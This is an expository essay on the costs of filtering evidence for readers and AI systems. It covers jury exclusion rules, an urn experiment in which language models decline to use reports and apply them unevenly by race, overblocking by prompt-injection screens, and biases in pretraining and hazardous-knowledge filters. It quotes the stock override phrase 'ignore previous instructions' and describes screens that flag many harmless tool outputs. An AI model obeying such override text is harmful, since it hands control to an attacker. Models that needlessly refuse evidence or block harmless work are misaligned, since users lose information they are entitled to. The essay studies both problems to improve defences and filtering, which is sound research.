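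This argument supports excluding evidence as a form of insurance, because Bull and Watson calculate how bad the mismatch could be but don't estimate how often it happens. They also acknowledge that experienced lawyers may help to align litigants' beliefs. The model fits some web pages quite well. For example, a company selling a supplement knows the results of all its tests and chooses which to publish, so a rule that excludes sellers' own test results could protect even a careful reader.

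### Epistemic spillovers

Removing a piece of evidence can make a reader right about one question but wrong about another. In 2025, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi used an invented murder case to raise this objection to epistemic paternalism.

Wadsworth has killed Green, and Mustard knows it. Wadsworth's fingerprints are on the weapon, he has no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Mustard also knows that someone saw Scarlett leave the mansion that evening. Peacock hasn't heard about the sighting, but she knows that Scarlett and Green had a bitter divorce, and Mustard thinks she gives the divorce too much weight. He therefore tells her about the evidence against Wadsworth and leaves out the sighting. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

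But Peacock, unlike Mustard, knows that Scarlett works for an insurance company and has gambling debts to pay off soon. If Mustard had told her about the sighting, she would have realized from these facts that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. Withholding evidence because of one question can unintentionally affect what someone believes about another, which Joshi calls an epistemic spillover. It can also harm other people. If Peacock has nothing to tell the police about Scarlett, they might pursue an innocent person, and Mustard would be partly responsible.

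To avoid the spillover, Mustard would have needed to know what else Peacock knew and how the sighting might combine with it. More generally, a gatekeeper needs to understand the target question, the other questions the item bears on, and the reader's existing evidence. Joshi thinks few people understand all three. Expertise is narrow, while policy questions cross many fields, so a climate scientist who withholds a finding can't easily predict how it would have affected someone's views on economic policy. People also misjudge what their opponents think. In the United States, for instance, supporters of each party underestimate how much the other side values democratic principles.

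This problem is harder for developers who filter pretraining data, because the model combines each document with billions of others and the developers must choose what to remove long before users ask their questions. Researchers have begun to measure how much related knowledge a model loses when they remove dangerous material from its training data.

Defenders of exclusion can reply that a spillover is a harm to weigh against the benefits, and that it is sometimes very small. Joshi accepts this for criminal trials, where the verdict matters far more than whatever else jurors come to believe about the defendant, and jurors can look up anything they like after the trial. The same reasoning applies to an AI filter that screens pages for a single narrow question, but not to a pretraining filter, which removes a document for every question anyone might later ask.

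Removing an item can also have good side effects. A fabricated clinical trial might mislead readers about several drugs, so deleting it would help with all of them. Joshi doubts that good and bad side effects balance out in general, because people are mostly good at seeing where new evidence points and usually lose something when they get less of it. This argument is reasonable for genuine evidence but much weaker for forgeries that readers can't recognise.

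Joshi suggests a less drastic method, which the philosopher Endre Begby has described. An expert can mention the misleading item and explain that researchers have already taken it into account. The reader can then still use the fact for other purposes.

### What jurors do with the gaps

Exclusion can also fail because readers guess at what is missing. American civil trials often keep jurors from hearing about insurance, lawyers' fees and settlement talks. Researchers rarely observe how jurors respond. Diamond (2006) recounts in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* that new legislation banned the recording of federal jury deliberations after a University of Chicago team taped several civil juries.

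The Arizona Jury Project is the main exception. The Pima County Superior Court let researchers videotape 50 civil trials, including the jurors' deliberations. According to Diamond, the jurors, lawyers and litigants cooperated. The jurors therefore presumably knew about the cameras, which might have made them more careful about forbidden subjects.

Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar use preliminary data from 40 of these juries in *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001). They reject the idea that a jury is a blank slate, considering only what it hears at trial, and they doubt that a ban on mentioning a topic always keeps jurors from thinking about it. They distinguish conditions in which keeping jurors uninformed is likely to help from those that call for another approach, but they don't propose abolishing such bans.

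Greene, Hayman and Motyl later gave 90 mock juries a summary of a car accident and recorded their discussions to count how often jurors brought up these subjects. JD Supra reports that 96% of the juries discussed at least one forbidden topic. A jury can mention insurance without changing its award, so this figure doesn't measure the topics' effect on awards. Mock jurors working from a short summary may also speculate more than jurors who have sat through a full trial.

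Even so, a wrong guess about a withheld fact can do more damage than the fact itself would have. A juror who assumes that an uninsured driver has insurance might award more money than if the court had told them the truth. *Provisional Assumptions* proposes that judges tell jurors what to assume about an excluded subject, for example that the defendant has no insurance, instead of telling them to ignore it.

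Explaining the reason for a rule may also help. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper ran an experiment with a complex price-fixing case, where the law triples any damages the jury awards, and varied what jurors learned about the tripling. Jurors were more likely to follow the judge's instructions when given an explanation than when given only an order. This counts against the premise that removal works better than explanation, at least for some kinds of information.

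AI systems can also fill gaps, but unlike jurors, they usually have no indication that information has been withheld. If an allowlist excludes every page on a supplement's side effects, the model may still answer questions about them from what it learned in pretraining.

### Deleting a report or discounting it

A gatekeeper who doubts a source can delete its report, or pass it on and let the reader give it less weight. The two urns show the difference. Suppose they are equally likely again, and a reporter who is right 80% of the time says that the chip was red. If the chip came from the red urn, this could be a red chip reported correctly or a blue chip reported wrongly:

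P("red" | red urn) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The same calculation for the blue urn gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The report therefore raises the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. Seeing the chip directly would have raised it to 70%, and deleting the report would have left it at 50%.

Deleting a report has the same effect as assuming the reporter is right exactly half the time, and the resulting error grows as reports accumulate. Suppose ten such reporters each draw their own chip from the same urn, putting it back afterwards, and seven say "red" while three say "blue". The probability of the red urn should now be 88%, but a filter that deletes unreliable reports would leave it at 50%. Discounting is clearly better if the reader can do it, so the case for deletion depends on readers like the player who took every report as certain.

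Language models sometimes discard a report that has passed every filter. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues tested this with a version of the urn game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026). Each model saw one chip and then read another participant's report about a second chip. The report was true 80% of the time, but the researchers didn't tell the model this. They asked it to state the reporter's reliability from 0 to 1, and counted an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to use the report.

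The researchers described the reporter in 22 ways, such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed", and kept the urns, chips and reports the same across descriptions. They ran 30 sessions for each description on each of ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic, 6,600 in total. Some models ran at both low and high "effort", a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before answering.

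| Model and effort | Declined Black-described reporters | Declined white-described reporters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5, low and high | 0% | 0% |

The gap of 46% to 9% was the widest. Terra declined white-described reporters more often, and Opus never declined anyone, so the bias is not common to all language models. Luna answered 0.5 five times as often for one stranger as for another when the evidence was identical. That difference is unjustified, even though 0.5 is a defensible answer for a stranger whose honesty is completely unknown.

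An audit that leaves out the declined sessions could easily miss the problem. When Luna at high effort did assess a reporter, it gave Black-described reporters slightly more trust than white-described ones, 0.85 compared with 0.81, so the model would appear to slightly favour them. With the declined sessions counted at 0.5, the averages are 0.69 for Black-described reporters and 0.78 for white-described ones. Leaving those sessions out creates the same selection effect in the auditor's data.

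Warnings made things worse. When Arnold and colleagues told Luna at low effort that the participant's reports "are not always accurate", its trust in the reporters it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. However, it declined 72% of Black-described reporters instead of 34%, and 37% of white-described ones instead of 13%. The model responded to this call for caution mainly by deleting more reports. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant also made things worse, as it then declined between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters with no description.

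Letting the models learn from results worked much better. In a longer version of the game, the same reporter gave twelve reports, and the researchers showed the model the reporter's chip after each round. They scored each stated reliability as 1 minus the squared error, judged against whether the report was true. A model that always said 0.8 would average 0.84, and one that always said 0.5 would average 0.75. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between reporters described as Black and those described as white was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested.

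Scoring alone did not have this effect. When Luna at low effort knew it was being scored but never learned whether the reports were true, it declined nearly every reporter and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. An AI search system also usually gets no feedback on which pages were right. Its developers could still test it on questions with known answers to see whether it learns to discount weak sources without deleting them.

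## Harmless text that classifiers remove by mistake

Withholding evidence for a reader's benefit requires knowing which items would do harm. In most AI pipelines, a classifier makes this judgment, and developers can measure how often it is wrong. Overblocking means removing items that the filter's purpose gives no reason to remove, as when a pornography filter removes a page about breast cancer. Removing a bomb-making manual is not overblocking if the filter is meant to remove such manuals, even if the model also loses some ordinary chemistry.

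### Why most removed pages can be harmless

Suppose a developer runs a classifier over a million pages, of which 0.1% are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful pages | Harmless pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Kept | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |

Of the 10,980 pages that the classifier removes, 91% are harmless. It wrongly removes only 1% of harmless pages, but there are 999 harmless pages for every harmful one. The problem can easily go unnoticed in a laboratory test. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless pages, the same classifier would remove 990 harmful pages and 10 harmless ones, so only 1% of its removals would be mistakes.

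The developer still keeps 99% of the harmless pages, so the loss is smaller than the 91% figure suggests. If the errors are random, the model loses very little, since most facts appear on many pages. Errors concentrated in one subject do more damage. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless pages are about drug overdoses, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them because they resemble instructions for poisoning someone. That subject loses 1,000 pages instead of 100, but the overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.09%, so a developer who checks the average will probably not notice.

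Errors can also cluster within a subject. Suppose 2,000 of the overdose pages state the dose at which a common painkiller becomes dangerous, and the classifier flags 40% of those but only 2.5% of the other 8,000. It still removes 1,000 pages in total, but the share of overdose pages that state the dangerous dose falls from 20% to 13%. If two more filters independently make errors at the same rates, only 432 of the 2,000 pages remain, and they make up less than 6% of the overdose pages left. The model may then learn a lot about overdoses but little about how much of the drug causes one.

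### Web filters in libraries

Libraries and schools had this problem two decades ago, when they installed software to block pornography. A 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that stricter settings blocked many more health pages but hardly any more pornography. The white paper *Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search* warns that these filters may block legitimate health sites, particularly those about sexuality.

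Filters on library computers and filters on what an AI model reads can both block pages about contraception by mistake, because these pages share much of their vocabulary with pornography. Someone at a library computer usually sees a notice that the software has blocked a page, and can ask a librarian for help or try another computer, but an AI model rarely gets such a notice.

### Screens for planted instructions

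An AI system's nearest equivalent of a library filter is the screen that checks incoming text for hidden commands, known as prompt injection. Attackers often write phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so a screen can learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAIv2, then a leading open-source screen, classed the question as an attack.

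Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure how common such errors are. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests to find words typical of attacks, then had a language model write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of those words. People checked the prompts. Li and Liu ran the screens on these prompts and, separately, on real attacks.

| Screen | Harmless NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
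|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 97% |
| Deepset | 95% | 92% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 79% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 13% | 77% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 53% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 28% |

Li and Liu tested classifiers on 339 harmless prompts, and PromptGuard, made by Meta, let through only three. The test overstates how much harmless text a typical user would lose, because Li and Liu chose words likely to set off false alarms and used short prompts instead of web pages. A low rate of false alarms doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier works well. LlamaGuard3 flagged only one harmless prompt, but it missed most of the attacks.

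Some of this overblocking comes from poor training and can be avoided. Li and Liu tested their screen on each word fragment in its vocabulary to find those it classed as attacks on their own. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing these fragments, added them to the training data and retrained the screen from scratch. The retrained screen flagged 13% of NotInject prompts, down from 36%, and caught 77% of attacks, up from 76%.

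Newer classifiers do better on the same prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none.

But a screen that scores well on prompts may not do as well on the text that AI agents read. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools, and each tool returns text, such as a list of flights or a confirmation that a password has changed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports tests of screens on harmless tool outputs from two standard sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Li and Liu's screen, later renamed PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs, but only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails.

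These errors add up, because a task can fail if the screen blocks any one of the outputs it needs. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks and PIGuard 59.8%. Other screens rarely flagged harmless outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of those from AgentDojo and 0.7% of those from τ-bench, and the two models in Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0.0% on AgentDojo. Screens that did badly on one set of tasks tended to do badly on the other, so developers can identify them by testing on the kind of text their agents will read.

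Large general-purpose models also block too much harmless text when developers use them as screens. In tests on web pages in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged between 19% and 28% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but scored slightly lower on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. If a reranker passes on ten harmless pages and the screen's errors are independent, a 20% error rate means the answering model loses two pages on average and has an 89% chance of losing at least one. At a 4% error rate, that chance is 34%.

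In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the screens gave near-certain attack scores to some harmless texts that used security vocabulary but did not try to override a model's instructions. The screens had probably learned words and layouts that often accompany attacks but also appear in security manuals and policy documents, though the researchers did not test this directly. They tried every threshold from 0 to 1, and none removed the trade-off between catching attacks and sparing harmless text. Such a screen could therefore remove some of the best pages on defending against prompt injection while possibly removing none about recipes.

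### Word lists and harm classifiers in pretraining

A pretraining filter affects every answer the model will give, while a reading-time screen removes a page from only one answer, and the user can search again with a different system. Researchers first documented the mistakes of pretraining filters in detail for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text used to train Google's T5 model. C4's developers dropped every document that contained any word from a blocklist of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene queries.

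In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual.

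They also used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents. The removal rates imply that its share was about 0.11% before the blocklist, so the list worsened an existing scarcity. The dialect model is a rough tool for whole web pages because it learned from tweets and the racial make-up of the places where people wrote them.

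*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) extended this work to seven filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping out harmful text, from word lists to human review. Recent reports gave little detail, and those for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy.

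Stranisci and Hardmeier then took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and used Wikidata, an open database, to identify the people named in them. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions on average. They divided the mentions by gender and by origin, either Western or "post-colonial", which included minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

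| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
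| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first five filters target harmful text, and each removed the largest share from one of the two groups of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase women's underrepresentation. The direction is clear, but the overall balance changes little. By these figures, women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, which had the largest effect of the five. The quality classifiers removed far more text, but more of it from men, and the one based on OpenWebText would raise women's share to 24.7%.

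The table counts correct removals as well as mistakes. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so some of the gap comes from filters working as their developers intended. Other removals are harder to defend, such as those triggered by "married to" and "of white", which were among the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list. The classifiers also disagreed with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, so the choice of filter largely determines which text the model loses.

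Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences to find out how many removals people would consider mistaken. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that pretraining filters had flagged. One of these described scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it, and one of the students wanted to keep it as health information. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% isn't an estimate of the filters' usual error rate, although it is close to the 91% in the invented example.

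They also report that, among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures can't show how often the list would remove an ordinary sentence about either group.

### What quality classifiers prefer

Quality classifiers remove much more text than harm filters do, and their mistakes are harder to identify because "quality" has no agreed meaning. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI used a classifier that scored web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

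Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but the individual effects were modest. With other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average probability that the classifier would call an article high quality. The measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much bigger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food.

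A news outlet's factual reliability made no detectable difference to its articles' scores. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and the two sets of scores had similar distributions. A developer who expects such a filter to remove false stories will lose harmless text without getting that benefit.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied whose web pages filters remove. It used the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify each site's subject, its location and, for individuals, the person's occupation, and then applied ten quality and language filters to another page from the same site. One filter, a set of simple rules that Google DeepMind had used for its Gopher model, removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers but only 16% of those by counsellors. It also removed 47% of pages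 from women's fashion sites, compared with 19% from law sites.

Some of those removals were justified. Many of the fashion pages listed product names and had probably relied on photographs, so they held little text worth learning from. The language filters made clearer mistakes. Every page in the study had already passed one test for English, but a language detector called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained foreign names that the detector mistook for another language. Others gave the same text in two languages, so the filter discarded the English along with the translation. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas real pipelines apply several in a row.

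### Pages lost in text extraction

A page can also fail a quality filter because of the extractor, the program that pulled out its text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three widely used extractors on the same web pages and applied identical filters to the results. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. A developer who uses a single extractor therefore loses many pages that the same filter would have accepted if a different extractor had pulled out the text.

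The loss barely shows on standard tests of language ability, where models trained on each extractor's output got similar scores. Li and colleagues found a larger difference on questions about tables. They trained models with seven billion parameters on mixtures in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables. The model scored 11.9% when the extractor resiliparse had processed those pages, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model trained without the extra pages scored 1.1%, so jusText, which generally deletes tables altogether, had removed nearly everything in them that helped with these questions.

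As a remedy, Li and colleagues ran all three extractors and kept any page that passed the filters in at least one version. This gave them up to 71% more text, or 58% after another round of removing near-duplicates, without lowering the models' scores on standard tests.

### The case for not filtering at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a model can learn from bad text without harm when developers have enough computing power. If so, every page that a quality filter removes is a needless loss. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that simple methods that make better use of computing power eventually outperform methods built on human judgement.

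Their main experiment used a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens. They made five filtered versions, which kept between 50.4% and 2.1% of the sample, and trained models of various sizes on each, often repeating the same text many times. They then tested how well each model predicted text from three collections of relatively clean writing. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without filtering. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions, even though the test text was much closer to what the filters keep than to the raw web.

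Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk text. Random strings of letters hurt small models but did less damage to larger ones. But real documents with their words in random order helped a model with 330 million parameters after enough training. The exception was a mix with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and they expect that version to catch up too. They attribute the benefit to information that remains in shuffled text. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together.

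They also give a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose the training data mixes several tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart, and the model has room for *r* independent patterns. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … , the lowest error the model can reach is:

lowest error = σ<sub>*r*+1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>*r*+2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + unavoidable noise

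A small model has to leave some patterns out, and junk takes up space that useful text could fill. Once *r* is at least the number of patterns, the extra terms disappear and the junk does no damage.

Raw text outperforms filtered text only with an enormous amount of computing. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a 670-million-token sample before the raw text beat RefinedWeb, a standard filtered version. It needed about three passes over two billion tokens and ten passes over ten billion. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would become the better choice at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both extend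 it from ten billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. Mohri and colleagues say that filtering will still matter when computing power limits training, as it does for every developer now.

The experiments also leave out much of what goes into building a commercial model. Mohri and colleagues did not train their models further to answer questions or follow instructions, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their web text dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated writing, and small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full collection.

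The researchers barely tested false information, which they expect to be more harmful than gibberish. A model that repeatedly reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn it. In a brief check on four exam subjects, they found far more web documents supporting the correct answers than contradicting them, but that is weak evidence about subjects where false claims are common. All five filters were designed to improve quality or select a language, so the experiments don't address text that developers remove because it is accurate and dangerous, which a larger model would presumably learn better.

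## Removing dangerous or toxic material from training data

Developers also remove some text because its accuracy makes it harmful, such as a page that correctly explains how to grow a dangerous virus. The same page may teach a model biology that doctors and vaccine researchers need. Losing that knowledge is an epistemic spillover, and it can occur even if the filter makes no mistakes.

Researchers measure what a model loses through filtering by training two models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and giving both the same tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, such experiments can be expensive and error prone, and results come slowly. Most published experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

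### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. Their filter had two stages:

1. *Blocklist.* A language model read 24,453 scientific papers on weapons-related biology and listed their characteristic terms. The final list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article by the non-profit laboratory that worked on the project with the UK AI Security Institute. A program searched every training document for these terms, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks because they contained fewer than two.
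2. *Classifier.* A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read each document that contained two or more of the terms. It estimated the probability that the document was hazardous, and the filter dropped any document above a threshold.

Searching for words takes very little computing, so the blocklist runs first, and the classifier can skip most of the text. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

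The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage, which used more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter worked the same way in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The team replaced these documents with others that contained listed terms but that the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on a similar amount of science.

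Both versions accepted many false positives. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the blocklist alone removed. Where the weak filter used the classifier, the team set the threshold at 0.0105, so it removed any document with an estimated chance of being hazardous of 1.05% or more.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

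| Model | Weapons-related biology, options shown | Weapons-related biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% in the first three columns. The filtered models did little or no better than that when the options were hidden. When they could see the options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because a model can rule out some answers by comparing them. The weak filter did not visibly reduce general knowledge, while the strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points.

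The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore retrieve and use the facts that the filter had removed.

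A company could use this by giving vetted scientists a model connected to a restricted database and everyone else the same model without it. O'Brien and colleagues also argued that a search tool limits how much help the model adds, since a person who can search for a text could read it directly. That argument has weakened as AI agents do more of the searching, reading and planning.

The team also tried replacing hazardous papers with false ones. An AI model rewrote the papers to include errors, and the team added the false versions to the final stage of training. This did not reliably suppress the hazardous knowledge, and some models' scores on the weapons-related questions went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

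Filtering withstands later retraining better than safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but enough training on the filtered subject can restore much of the missing knowledge.

### Losses in nearby subjects

General tests can miss the losses that matter most. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology separately with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the weapons-related questions. A hospital would care about the knowledge in that overlap. A model could do well on the harmless biology questions even if it had lost much of what an infectious disease specialist needs.

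Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the damage from filtering changes with the classifier's threshold in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their classifier flagged documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they replaced those documents with others to keep the number of training examples the same. Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

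At the threshold Chen and colleagues preferred, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, and the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filter was therefore precise but left two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place.

Their experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a classifier in advance. The one that did best on labelled test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the full collection. When the team used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained without filtering, although the filtering was meant to make it do worse. The test documents were AI-written answers to exam questions,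 and real web pages may look different. The screens for planted instructions that did well on web pages but badly on tool outputs had a similar problem.

Filtering has separated subjects most cleanly in models trained on data other than ordinary language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to predict the missing parts of proteins, much as a language model predicts missing words. They trained some models on a large protein database and others on the same database without viral proteins, then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations.

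Larger models generally predict these effects better. As the filtered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they gained on average only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, while two other virus families showed almost none.

This filter could select viral proteins by label because the protein database records which organism each protein comes from. Web pages have no such labels, and one paragraph may be useful to both a vaccine developer and a weapons maker. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) states that hazardous and benign knowledge "share vocabulary, concepts, and causal structures".

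### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is hazardous. Discarding the page also removes its harmless sentences, but if such pages are kept, the model can learn a surprising amount from the hazardous sentences scattered across them. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages in 2019, the model picked up some basic French from short quotations in those pages.

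Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered tokens instead. Their models were too small to have measurable weapons skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. The method has three steps:

1. *Label a sample.* They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable topics. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to adjacent tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" as well as the word "catheter".
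2. *Train a small classifier on the labelled sample.* Running the labelling tool on all the training text would take too much computing. The classifier reads the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.
3. *Pretrain without learning from the flagged tokens.* In one version, called loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a blank placeholder also hides them from view.

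Rathi and Radford first compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology.

They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both filters became more effective as the models grew.

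A model's prediction error falls slowly as computing increases, so a modest difference in error can correspond to a huge difference in computing. The 7,000-fold figure therefore does not mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly after token filtering, and their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not change noticeably.

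In written answers to people's everyday health questions, the model trained with token removal was correct less than a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. It gave wrong answers instead of stating that it lacked the information. Some were repetitive nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Others were coherent but false, which is more dangerous for a reader who cannot tell that they are guesses.

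Token filtering also depends on good labels. Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors made the filter much less effective, but that a poor classifier could still work if they lowered its threshold for flagging tokens and trained the model for longer. The lower threshold produces more false positives, which remove some of the harmless text that token filtering was meant to keep.

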